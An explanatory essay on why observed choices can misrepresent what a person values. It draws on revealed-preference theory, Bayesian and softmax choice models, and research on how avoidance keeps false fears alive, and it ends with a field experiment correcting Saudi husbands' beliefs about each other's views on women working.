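# Revealed and reflective preferences: when behaviour does not show what an agent values

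## How beliefs and values together produce a choice

A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from an agent's choices. Someone who regularly takes the train when she could have flown has a revealed preference for the train. A reflective preference is what a person would prefer after correcting relevant false beliefs and thinking the matter over. The two are often the same. They differ when a person acts on a mistake, and exaggerated fear is a common one. The traveller may like flying but take the train because she thinks that planes crash far more often than they do. An observer who concludes that she dislikes flying is then wrong about what she values, even with a perfect record of her journeys.

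Several fields infer values from behaviour. Economists do this to judge how well off people are. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin describe the traditional method as observing people's choices and assuming that those choices are fully rational. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer an agent's reward function from its observed actions. A reward function gives states and actions numerical scores that represent what the agent values.

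### Belief and value in a single action

People usually explain an action by citing a desire and a belief, an approach philosophers call "folk psychology". In an example from *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021), a person's desire for coffee and her belief that a mug holds coffee together cause her to drink from it. If she thought the mug held tea, she might leave it alone, even though her taste for coffee was unchanged.

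People value most of what they do only because of what they believe it will bring about or prevent. This is instrumental value, as opposed to final value, which belongs to what an agent wants for its own sake. A patient who swallows a pill, for example, wants it only as a means to relief from pain. If she comes to believe that the pill is chalk, it loses all its value for her, but she still values relief as much as before.

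Decision theorists write this dependence as a sum. The expected value of an action *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · V(*o*),

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, V(*o*) is the value of an outcome to the agent, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the agent gives to the outcome if she takes the action. The probabilities are the agent's own, whether or not they are right. A belief error is a gap between the probabilities an agent acts on and those that its evidence or the facts support. Such an error changes the expected value of an action, and so the action itself, without touching any V.

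Approach is behaviour meant to bring about something the agent wants, and avoidance is behaviour meant to prevent a bad result that the agent expects from an action. The same outward act can be either. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the case of a man who joins a riot against the government. His action shows that he would rather riot than stay out, which is close to a truism. It does not show that he wants a change of government, since he may have joined only because he thought staying out was dangerous.

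### Samuelson's programme

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to free the theory of consumer demand from unobservable quantities. Economists then explained demand through a consumer's preferences, which they represented by a utility function, and most thought utility could not be measured. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts that Samuelson took this to mean that economics had a weak empirical basis. He wanted to derive the theory's predictions about demand from restrictions on observable choice alone, a plan he described as "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala, *Preferences*, 2019).

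Samuelson's central restriction, later known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a consumer who picks one batch of goods when she could have had a second does not, on another occasion, pick the second when she could have had the first. Suppose a shopper can afford either six apples or four oranges and takes the apples. If on Friday she can again afford either and takes the oranges, she breaks the axiom, and no single stable strict ranking fits both purchases. An observer can check this from till receipts, without asking her anything.

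The weak axiom did not imply everything that the older theory did. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom, which also rules out longer cycles of choice, and showed that with it the two theories had the same consequences for demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Beck remarks that a programme intended to eliminate utility had thus produced tools for deriving it. Economists now use such functions to predict a person's choices in unobserved situations.

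These results assume that every relevant belief the chooser holds is correct. Guala points out that Samuelson built his theory for choice without risk, by consumers who have perfect information about what they are choosing. The theory therefore leaves beliefs out. That may do little harm when a shopper is comparing apples and oranges, but it means the theory cannot account for a person who acts on a false fear.

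Much of the later dispute concerns the claim that preferences in economics are simply patterns of choice, not mental states. Analysing till receipts does not require a claim this strong, and historians disagree about whether Samuelson held it. Many economists who speak of revealed preference mean only that choices are the usual evidence for preferences, and Guala finds this weaker view reasonable. But interpreting that evidence still requires knowing what the person believed.

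### Romeo's choice

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. His best-known illustration comes from *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) and is retold in a student essay, *Recontextualizing Revealed Preference Theory*. Romeo could live with Juliet, but he kills himself, only because he believes she is already dead. An observer who equates preference with choice must say that Romeo preferred death to a life with Juliet, which is absurd. Hausman concludes that "preferences influence choices only via beliefs".

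Romeo is mistaken about which options he has, since he believes a life with Juliet is no longer possible when it still is. Guala gives an everyday version, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli although they rank it and Pizza Vesuvio in opposite orders. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes, falsely in Hausman's retelling, that it is closed tonight.

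A person can also be wrong about what an option is. Beck takes from Thoma the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict that she would take another, and will probably be wrong. Even economists who want only to forecast Sam's behaviour, and care nothing about her inner life, will therefore do badly if they leave out her belief.

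Hausman (2023) adds in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter, for example, chooses a ballot paper but not who wins. To predict how she will vote between two new candidates, an analyst has to infer from her past votes which policies and personalities she favours, even though she never chose among these directly. If people had preferences only about the immediate objects of choice, the only explanation for any choice would be that the person preferred that option.

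The student essay defends revealed preference by considering more choices. It treats Romeo's suicide as one decision among many. If he were offered a choice between dying and living with a Juliet who is alive, he would choose life, and if he were invited to dinner with her, he would go. On this view his preference is the whole collection of choices, and the scene in the tomb is an unrepresentative sample. More choices do narrow the possibilities, though how far they can do so is a question about identification that needs separate treatment. But the new question about Romeo helps only because its wording includes the fact he had wrong, that Juliet is alive. Hausman replies to this defence too, arguing that a hypothetical choice is a prediction about what someone would choose if she believed that she faced certain options, and that a disposition to choose that depends on a belief is already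 a mental preference.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

Philosophers have offered a more careful defence, which accepts that beliefs matter. In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Johanna Thoma accepts a "limited mentalism". An economist must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them, including any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. The economist can then still treat preference as choice among the options so described. Tony never chose Pizza Bella Napoli over an open Pizza Vesuvio, because he did not think Pizza Vesuvio was an option. His choice therefore reveals no preference for Bella Napoli over Vesuvio, so the case is no longer a counterexample.

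Thoma wants to treat preferences as patterns of choice so that decision theory can apply generally. People act from habit, impulse, a sense of duty or long deliberation, and psychologists do not agree on how these work. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are only patterns of choice, one formal theory covers every consistent chooser, and economists do not have to explain the processes that produce the choices.

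Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be ordinary desires. Suppose a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and thinks tea will keep her calmer. A consistent ranking of her options has to separate "tea before an important meeting" from "tea on a relaxed day", and do the same for every other circumstance that could affect her choice. Few people have such detailed attitudes. Thoma would rather treat the ranking as a summary of behaviour, from which an analyst can infer the simpler desires that explain it, in this case for a good taste and for calm.

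Clarke, another defender, treats "preference" as a technical term. On Beck's account of this position, saying that someone has a preference just means that she would choose one option over another in certain circumstances. A defender can then count her beliefs among those circumstances. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to a different objection, that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. She argues that this objection rests on the wrong view of explanation, and that revealed preference theorists should adopt a unificationist view, on which a theory explains many facts by fitting them into a few patterns.

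The critics reply that each of these defences relies on what it was meant to avoid. Hausman observes that on Thoma's proposal Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, because one chose Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio and the other chose it when he believed he could not. An observer could not tell these choices apart, so the objects of choice are no longer observable. Beck objects to Thoma's rule that a description must include the features that would alter the choice. He argues that those are simply the features the agent cares about, so the economist has used information about her motives after all, under another name. Beck also thinks that the advantages of the black box can be had more easily. One can define a mental state by its causal role, whatever mechanism plays that role, and then speak of the preferences of very different agents without examining their inner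 workings.

Hausman notes that observed behaviour has no more of the rankings' fine detail than ordinary desires do. An observer sees only that the woman drinks coffee one day and tea the next. An analyst who attributed the tea to the meeting will be surprised when she drinks tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat.

Beck considers whether one choice could cause another. Suppose a woman picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If someone guided her hand to the tea in the first case and changed nothing else about her, she would still take the coin toss for coffee. The two choices are linked because they share an underlying cause. A defender can reply that the context causes the choice, and Beck grants this. But in many economic models, the context includes what people expect others to do, and an expectation is a belief.

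The critics' simplest evidence is how economists build their models. Many models contain one function for what the agent values and another for the probabilities she assigns. Beck points out that the first function alone does not determine what she will choose, which would be odd if it only described her choices. The modeller also cannot infer her beliefs from her behaviour and then her preferences from those beliefs. Guala calls this circular, because inferring beliefs from behaviour requires already knowing the preferences.

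Thoma's defence may well succeed as an account of what economists mean by "preference". It is much less useful for learning what a person values, because it requires knowing the person's beliefs first, and behaviour does not show what those are.

### The silent employee

Even together, beliefs and values do not fully determine a choice. In *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* (2016), Berneman imagines an investor who wants the larger return and believes that soybeans offer it, but ends up with a mutual fund because of a slip or a momentary emotion. An observer who knew her beliefs exactly would still wrongly infer that she prefers lower returns.

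Models of choice commonly allow for such lapses with a softmax rule, also called Boltzmann choice. It assumes that an agent chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value:

P(*a*) = exp(β · EV(*a*)) / Σ exp(β · EV(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all available options *b*. The number β is the agent's sensitivity to value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option, by her own lights, more and more reliably. The rule makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones.

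Now consider an employee who never speaks in meetings. Give silence the value 0. Speaking has a value *v* to her, which covers everything about it except the risk of humiliation. She believes that the chance of humiliation is *p*, and humiliation would cost her *L*. The expected value of speaking is then

EV(speak) = *v* − *p* · *L*.

Suppose the true chance of humiliation is 0.02. The person sitting there in silence could be any of at least three quite different kinds of people.

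| Explanation of the silence | *v* | *p* | *L* | Expected value of speaking, as she sees it | Expected value at the true chance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) False belief | 2 | 0.6 | 10 | −4 | 1.8 |
| (b) Dislike of speaking | −3.8 | 0.02 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| (c) Accurate belief and great dread | 2 | 0.02 | 300 | −4 | −4 |

With β = 1, the softmax rule gives each of the three a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 2 percent, of speaking in any one meeting. A colleague who sits through thirty meetings with any one of them will more likely than not hear nothing from her. All three also have the same revealed preference for silence over speaking, by a margin of 4.

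The three employees have very different values. The employee with the false belief would enjoy contributing and regards humiliation as unpleasant but bearable. She keeps quiet because she thinks humiliation is thirty times as likely as it really is. The employee who dislikes speaking would stay silent even if nobody could laugh at her, since the risk accounts for only 0.2 of the 4 points against speaking. The employee with great dread likes contributing as much as the one with the false belief and judges the risk correctly, but humiliation would be thirty times worse for her.

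At the true chance of humiliation, the employee with the false belief would gain 1.8 by her own values if she spoke, so she loses that much at each meeting where she stays silent. Once she knows the true chance, her reflective preference is to speak. Correcting the odds changes nothing for the other two, who already had them right. Whether longer thought ought to soften the dread, and whether the softened attitude would be more truly hers, depends on one's account of idealised preference. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, one critique of such accounts, questions whether there is an error-free chooser inside each person to be recovered.

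Thoma's proposal handles the employee with the false belief correctly, provided that someone knows what she believes. She prefers silence to "speaking with a 60 percent chance of humiliation", but that doesn't mean she prefers silence to speaking with a 2 percent chance. Her colleagues don't know her estimate and can see only whether she speaks. If they therefore describe the option as "speaking in the meeting", they will conclude that she has nothing she wants to say.

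Avoidance can still reflect what people value. A hiker who turns back from a cliff edge in fog acts on a sound belief and on the value she places on her life. The employee with great dread also stays silent because of something she cares about. The silence of the employee with the false belief partly reflects her values too. She does want to escape humiliation, and the figure of 10 fairly represents how much, but her probability of 0.6 is wrong.

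## How avoidance keeps a false fear alive

The silent employee with the false belief can find out how her colleagues would take her remarks only by making some. She has a chance to do so at every weekly meeting, but her fear keeps her from speaking.

The cycle begins with a cue, such as the chair asking for comments. She predicts that people will laugh at her if she speaks, so she avoids the risk by saying nothing, and nobody laughs. Two explanations fit this result. Her colleagues might have listened politely if she had spoken, or her silence might have prevented the laughter. Since she already thinks speaking is dangerous, she credits her silence and goes into the next meeting with the same belief.

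She overestimates the probability of humiliation if she speaks, P(humiliation | speak), putting it at 0.6 when it is 0.02. Because she stays silent, she observes only that nobody humiliates her when she says nothing. That observation is equally probable under either figure, so under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, it should not change her estimate. A perfect reasoner who started from the same estimate and made the same choices would stay just as wrong.

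People may do worse than the flawless reasoner. In *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022) suggest that people in fairly safe situations wrongly credit their own precautions for their safety. As the title indicates, taking precautions against something harmless can even strengthen the belief that the thing is dangerous.

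People can avoid a feared outcome while staying in the threatening situation. Psychologists call anything they do there to prevent that outcome a "safety behaviour". *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* (Wong and Pittig, 2021) gives the example of a socially anxious person who tries never to leave a pause in conversation, so as not to look nervous. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015), a review of the field, describes how some people who fear a panic attack on a plane will fly as long as they have a sedative in their pocket. An observer who counted their flights would see no avoidance, but even after landing safely every time, they still believe that flying without the pills would be dangerous.

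The cycle can also start without a bad experience. Krypotos and colleagues note that people learn to avoid things by watching someone else's fear or by hearing a warning. They describe an experiment by Augustson and Dougher in which participants learned to group arbitrary symbols into two sets. Participants then received shocks after one symbol from the first set and learned to prevent the shocks by pressing a button. Afterwards they also pressed the button for other symbols in that set, even though no shock had ever followed those symbols.

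### The dogs that kept jumping

Psychologists first studied this persistence closely in animals. Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne, in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning* (1953), placed dogs in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. They gave a warning signal and, ten seconds later, a severe shock through the floor on the dog's side. A dog that jumped the barrier in time avoided the shock, and most dogs learned to do so within a few trials. Solomon, Leon Kamin and Wynne then switched the shock off for good but kept giving the signal. Dogs typically kept jumping through 200 further trials, and they jumped sooner at the end than at the beginning.

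The leading theory of the time, Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, could not easily explain this. Mowrer held that an animal first learns to fear the signal and then learns to jump because jumping relieves the fear. If so, the fear should fade over a long run of signals without shocks, and the animal should then stop jumping. Solomon and Wynne suggested in 1954 that the dogs jumped too quickly for the fear to build up, so it could not fade.

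Martin Seligman and James Johnston offered a more cognitive explanation in 1973. They proposed that the dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. Every jump confirms the second expectation and leaves the first untested. Peter Lovibond later added that the expectation of shock also produces the fear. This explains why a dog that seems calm while it can jump becomes afraid again when the experimenter blocks its way.

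If an untested expectation keeps the dog jumping, then forcing a test should stop it. Krypotos and colleagues report that this generally works. When experimenters present the signal and block every escape, the animal stays and no shock comes, and it usually avoids less afterwards. Therapists use the same procedure with people, called response prevention.

Some false fears persist even after the agent has had evidence against them. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability*, a review, discusses a strain of rats that avoid shocks almost perfectly and so cannot notice when the shocks stop. Within a session without shocks, these rats do eventually avoid less, so they stay put and nothing happens to them. Yet they avoid again on the first trial of the next session.

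### A belief protected by a button

Seligman and Johnston had to infer their dogs' expectations from the behaviour they wanted to explain, but experimenters can ask people what they expect. In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) taught participants to fear neutral stimuli by pairing them with electric shocks, and then to prevent the shock by pressing a button. They then presented one of the feared stimuli repeatedly without any shock, a procedure called extinction that normally removes the fear. One group had the button available during this phase and the control group did not.

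In the final test, nobody had the button. The control group no longer expected a shock and showed little reaction in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with fear. The group that had been able to press the button still rated a shock as likely and still reacted strongly. Both groups had earlier seen the same stimulus pass without a shock, but the group with the button could explain this by their having pressed it. Lovibond and colleagues called the result "protection from extinction" and compare it to what happens when an anxious patient uses safety behaviours during therapy.

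Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by De Houwer and colleagues in which participants rated a shock as more likely after a danger signal when they could not make the avoidance response than when they could. They believed that the signal meant a shock unless they pressed the button, and pressing it kept that belief from being tested. Someone with this belief can look and feel quite calm while she has her precaution, so an observer could easily conclude that she has no fear.

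The more completely a precaution rules out the harm, the more it seems to protect the belief. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* compared precautions that made the threat impossible, precautions that only reduced it, and no precaution. In both experiments, people who could make the threat impossible failed to learn that it had gone. This fits the idea that people unlearn a fear by testing it, because when a precaution leaves some risk, they can still be surprised that no harm follows. The same paper calls the wider evidence on safety behaviours inconsistent.

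Some results suggest that avoidance does not always impair learning. The title of a recent animal study, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, states its main finding. Its introduction adds that patients may be more willing to go through exposure therapy, in which they face what they fear, if they can keep some safety behaviours. A precaution that gets someone to attend therapy could then lead to more learning than it prevents. The well-supported claim is therefore the fairly narrow one that avoidance preserves a false belief when it removes the only outcome that could have contradicted that belief.

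### The hot stove effect

The same thing can happen without shocks or much fear. Jerker Denrell and James March, two organisation theorists, described it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They took the name "hot stove effect" from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Anyone who repeats what has gone well and drops what has gone badly will learn more about what they repeat than about what they drop.

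Suppose newcomers to a town can cook at home, which they value at 0, or eat at a local restaurant. A good evening there is worth 3 to them and a bad one is worth −4. Seven evenings in ten are good, so the average is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9, and the restaurant is the better choice. The newcomers don't know this. Each judges the restaurant by the average of her own visits and stops going once that average falls below zero. Among 100 newcomers, the first two evenings would on average turn out like this:

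| First evenings | Newcomers | Their estimate of the restaurant | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 30 | −4 | Never return |
| Good, then bad | 21 | −0.5 | Never return |
| Good, then good | 49 | 3 | Keep going |

All 100 people have the wrong estimate. The 49 who overestimate the restaurant keep eating there, and further visits will bring their estimates down towards 0.9. The 51 who underestimate it have stopped going, 30 of them after one bad meal, so they get no more evidence. The group's average estimate is about 0.17. If everyone had to eat there twice, even after a bad first meal, the average would be 0.9, the correct value.

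The only mistake these people make in reasoning about what they have seen is to trust a small sample too much. Denrell and March point out that such learners come to avoid risky and unfamiliar options, which can look like a taste for safety. An observer who sees 51 people cooking at home will infer that they prefer it, but all 51 would rather eat out if they had accurate information.

Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook found this asymmetry in a computer game called BeanFest, which they described in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004). Players met beans that varied in shape, from round to oblong, and in number of speckles, from one to ten. Eating a good bean raised a player's energy, and eating a bad one lowered it by as much. Players learned a bean's value only if they ate it. When they later sorted the beans, they recognised the bad ones better than the good ones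 and often mistook good beans for bad. The difference went away when the experimenters revealed the value of every bean, including those the player had refused. So players were able to learn which beans were good, but they had stopped trying the ones they wrongly thought were bad. They also tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad, which would spread a false dislike to new objects.

In *The Limits of Learning* (2018), Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis studied what they call learning traps, false beliefs that persist however much experience a person gets. Their experiments concern a trap caused by selective attention. Suppose an item is harmful only when it has two features together, but a person who has been hurt notices just one of them and then avoids everything that has it. If each feature appears independently in half of the items, she avoids half of all items although only a quarter are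 harmful, so half of what she avoids is safe. Her rule seems to work because she never gets hurt, so she has no reason to look at the second feature. Rich and Gureckis found that people reliably fell into this trap and that several measures meant to help them did not eliminate it.

These experiments use points and beans, and it is unclear how far they apply to a lasting phobia. A current doctoral project at Utrecht University addresses that gap. According to *Learning in uncertain situations*, people often choose for comfort as well as for information, and early choices of this kind may sustain an irrational fear in someone who has never had a bad experience with what they fear.

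### Richard in the meeting

The psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley describe a clinical case of the cycle in *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* (2012). Their patient Richard, a man in his thirties, did well at work and had his colleagues' respect, but he severely doubted himself. In daily technical meetings he would think of something useful, tell himself he was probably wrong, and keep quiet.

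Richard's therapist asked him to imagine making a good comment and feeling sure of it. Richard thought of his father, an overbearing man whom people hated for laying down the law. He found that he expected people to hate him too if he sounded confident. On the book's reading, his self-doubt was a form of avoidance, because it kept him from speaking and so protected him from the hatred he expected. A colleague could reasonably have taken him for a modest man with few ideas. His fear came from one childhood example that he had applied to everyone.

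Richard wrote the expectation on a card and read it every day, without arguing against it. Two weeks later he described a meeting where he had thought of a solution but kept it to himself. Someone else then confidently proposed the same solution, and the others were pleased. The therapist had him relive the moment several times, keeping in mind both his certainty that people would hate him and the pleased faces around the table. At a later session Richard said that speaking up no longer seemed like a big deal. When the therapist tried to provoke the old fear, Richard found it odd that it had ever bothered him.

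The evidence that helped Richard came from a colleague's remark, and he could never have got it by staying silent. Yet he must have watched colleagues speak with confidence many times before without changing his mind. Ecker, Ticic and Hulley explain the difference by memory reconsolidation. On this theory, an emotional memory normally can't be changed, but it becomes open to change for a short time if a person recalls it vividly and meets something that contradicts it. The brain then stores the memory again in its altered form. They claim that all lasting emotional change in therapy works this way.

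Part of this theory has good experimental support. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux trained rats to fear a tone, reminded them of it, and injected a drug that blocks the making of new proteins in a part of the brain involved in fear. The rats largely lost the fear, but the drug had no such effect without the reminder. Later studies suggested that the reminder also has to contain a surprise.

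It is much less certain that this applies to Richard. When Richard Lane and colleagues proposed a similar theory of psychotherapy in 2015, some commentators objected that most of the evidence came from rats and electric shocks, which are very unlike a man's memories of his father. Others asked whether therapy changes the old memory at all or creates a new one that competes with it. Results in humans have also been inconsistent. Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported in 2010 that a reminder shortly before extinction stopped a learned fear from coming back, but a registered replication by Chalkia and colleagues in 2020 did not find a lasting effect.

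Richard's recovery is also a single case, and the people who developed the treatment chose it. Nobody can check whether the memory of his father caused his silence. The case illustrates well how a false prediction can be mistaken for a character trait, but it is weak evidence about what happens in the brain when the prediction changes.

### What fearful people will bet on

Unlike the fearful person described so far, who has one false belief about the danger, many people with phobias say they know a spider is harmless but are terrified of it anyway. Elsey (2020) notes in the doctoral thesis *Fighting against fear* that until 2013 the official diagnostic criteria for phobias required patients to recognise that their fear was irrational. Yet in questionnaires, phobic people endorse extreme claims, such as that their plane will probably crash within five minutes of takeoff. If they simply believed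 this, accident statistics should be enough to cure their fear.

Elsey draws on the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who distinguishes beliefs from "aliefs", which are automatic, emotional responses that persist even when they conflict with a person's considered opinion. Someone who hesitates to step onto a glass bridge may believe that it will hold her but "alieve" that she is about to fall.

In *Reality Cheque*, Gangadien, Schrijver and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by having participants bet money on their predictions. Their three experiments, with 49, 47 and 75 participants, compared people with high and low fear. Elsey's thesis, which contains an earlier version of this work, describes the procedure. Women with and without a fear of spiders learned that they would have to walk up to a large spider barefoot and touch it with a brush. They rated how likely various bad outcomes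 were, then bet on whether the one they had rated most likely would happen. Some did this in another room and some while standing beside the spider. To win the most money, a participant had to bet on what she actually thought would happen.

Gangadien and colleagues found that fearful participants gave much higher probability ratings than the others, but their bets differed far less consistently, even close to the threat. The third experiment prevented participants from anchoring their bets on ratings they had already given, and the difference in betting disappeared. The two groups also bet alike on neutral questions, so the fearful participants were not just more cautious gamblers. The researchers conclude that people may hold both an accurate and an inaccurate representation of the threat, and that which one they express depends on the person and the situation.

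With samples of this size, there may be a small difference that the experiment could not detect. The ratings also have a simpler interpretation. A frightened person who says "80 percent" may be reporting how afraid she is, using the only scale on the form. In Elsey's version, fearful participants' ratings correlated with their emotions but not with their bets, which is consistent with either interpretation.

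Neither measure shows which belief drives avoidance, because betting on a spider is a different act from running away from one. The answer matters to an observer. In the earlier example of the silent employee, speaking is worth 2 to her and humiliation would take away 10, so she should speak whenever she puts the risk below 0.2. Suppose she would bet as though the risk were 0.05 and still says nothing. She may be acting on a higher probability that she feels in the meeting. If so, her error is in that felt probability, and an observer who relied on her considered opinion would wrongly conclude that she dislikes speaking.

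Someone with a severe fear of spiders may also avoid them because she correctly predicts her own terror, without any false belief about bites. One of the outcomes Elsey asked about was being "so scared that it just feels absolutely terrible", and a person this afraid is probably right to expect it. Better information about spiders would do little for her unless it also made her less afraid.

### Avoidance as habit

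All these explanations assume that some belief, considered or felt, causes the avoidance. Claire Gillan and colleagues have argued that avoidance is sometimes a habit instead. Psychologists here use "habit" to mean a response that a cue triggers directly because the person has made it so often, whatever she now expects or wants from it.

In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2014), Gillan and colleagues tested 25 patients with the disorder and 25 people without it. Participants learned to press a pedal when a signal warned of a shock to one wrist or the other. After long training, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist, so pressing for that side no longer did anything. The patients kept pressing for that side more than the others did, although both groups understood equally well that no shock could come. Gillan and colleagues suggest that in some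 cases compulsions may lead to fears, the reverse of the usual explanation. A patient who finds herself checking the stove again, for example, may conclude that she must be afraid of a fire.

Work with rats partly supports the idea that long practice makes avoidance harder to stop. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned to avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform when a tone sounded. Some trained for 8 days and others for 20. For the next four days, the rats heard the tone without shocks and could not reach the platform. Afterwards, the rats trained for 20 days avoided more persistently. But they had also frozen more at the tone on the last of those four days, which is a sign of fear. They may have kept avoiding because they still expected a shock, which would explain their persistence without habit.

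A cleaner test removes the fear first and then gives the animal a chance to avoid. In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, the experimenters took the platform away and played the tone without shocks until every rat had largely stopped reacting to it, which took three to five days. They reasoned that if the rats had avoided only because they had failed to unlearn the threat, avoidance should be low when the platform came back, but some rats still stepped onto it.

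People do something similar. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) taught participants to cancel a shock by clicking a button. They then took the button away and presented the danger signal without shocks until the fear had faded. When the button was available again, participants went back to clicking. When they took it away a second time, the participants' sense of danger rose again, partly because they had resumed clicking.

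Clicking a button costs next to nothing, however, and this makes the result harder to interpret. Avoidance with a cost of *c* is worth while whenever

*p* · *L* > *c*,

where *p* and *L* are the chance and the cost of the harm, as before. If a shock counts for 10 and a click for 0.05, clicking makes sense at any probability above 0.005. A participant who thinks that the shocks have almost certainly stopped can still click as cheap insurance. Her action looks like a habit, or like a strong fear, and it is neither. Experimenters could tell these apart by making the click more expensive. Someone who clicks for insurance should soon stop, while a habit should be slower to respond.

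If a person decides afresh each time she presses, a thousand presses are a thousand pieces of evidence about what she believes and wants now, but habitual presses mostly reflect what she believed and wanted when she learned to press. An observer who mistakes habit for fresh decisions will credit her with a fear or dislike that she may no longer have. Researchers who correct people's beliefs in field experiments and then look for changes in behaviour face the same difficulty. A person who carries on as before may have liked things that way all along, or she may have accepted the correction and not yet lost the habit.

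## What happens when the false belief is corrected

A researcher who suspects that someone acted on a false belief can correct the belief and watch what the person does next. If the correction changes the behaviour while the options stay the same, the earlier behaviour depended on the belief.

Suppose someone shows the three silent employees good evidence that the true chance of humiliation is 0.02, and all three accept it. The employee with the false belief, who had put the chance at 0.6, goes from speaking at about 2 percent of meetings to about 86 percent under the softmax rule with β = 1. The other two stay as quiet as before. An observer can therefore use the correction to identify the employee with the false belief, but not to distinguish the one who dislikes speaking from the one with great dread.

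If the chair also promised to throw out anyone who laughed, the employee with great dread might start speaking too, and nobody could tell whether the evidence or the promise had led her to speak. Even when the options stay fixed, information can do more than correct one belief. An employee who hears that her colleagues welcome comments may come to value commenting more, or she may speak up to please whoever informed her.

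When her behaviour doesn't change after the correction, the result is just as hard to interpret, because she may not believe what she was told. If her belief moves only halfway from 0.6 to 0.02, it ends up at 0.31. Speaking is then worth −1.1 to her, and she still keeps quiet at three meetings out of four. A researcher who attended only one or two meetings would probably conclude that she dislikes speaking. It therefore helps to ask people afterwards what they now believe, though a habit can persist even after the belief that produced it has changed.

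### What Saudi husbands believed about each other

Husbands in Saudi Arabia commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4 percent had a wife who worked outside the home. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) suspected that this was due to pluralistic ignorance, rather than the near-universal objection one would infer from the figure alone. Under pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold one opinion, wrongly think that most others hold the opposite one, and act against their own view for fear of disapproval.

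The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and held sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, each man said whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed. The man with the closest guess won a $20 gift card. Across the sessions, 87 percent of the men agreed, but the average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent guessed too low for their own session.

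The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true result for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Three to five months later, the survey company phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since, and got usable answers from 381 of them.

| Outcome | Men not told the result | Men told the result | p-value |
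|---|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23.5% | 32.0% | 0.017 |
| Signed her up, among men who had guessed too low or exactly right | 21.4% | 33.5% | 0.004 |
| Signed her up, among men who had guessed too high | 30.9% | 28.2% | 0.369 |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% | 0.001 |
| Wife later had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% | 0.006 |
| Wife employed outside the home at the follow-up | 7.4% | 9.4% | 0.235 |

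The information raised sign-ups, applications and interviews, with low p-values, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large. The rise in employment was too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. Sign-ups rose only among the men who had not overestimated support, as one would expect if the corrected belief was responsible. However, the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant, so this comparison is only suggestive.

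Some men might have come to approve of women working because they learned that their neighbours did. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so they cannot rule this out. But most of the men approved from the start, and the effect was the same size among these men alone. Among the 65 who had been opposed, sign-ups rose by about 11 percentage points, which could be chance in so small a group. If the rise was real, the information may have persuaded these men, or they may have kept their opinion and stopped worrying about their reputation.

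The men might also have claimed to approve to please the researchers. To check, the team used a "list experiment" in a national survey of about 1,500 married men. Half saw three statements about the labour market and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half did the same with those three plus the statement about women working. The difference between the two averages shows the share of men who agree with the added statement, without any respondent revealing his own answer to it. Support was 80 percent by this method and 82 percent when the researchers asked directly.

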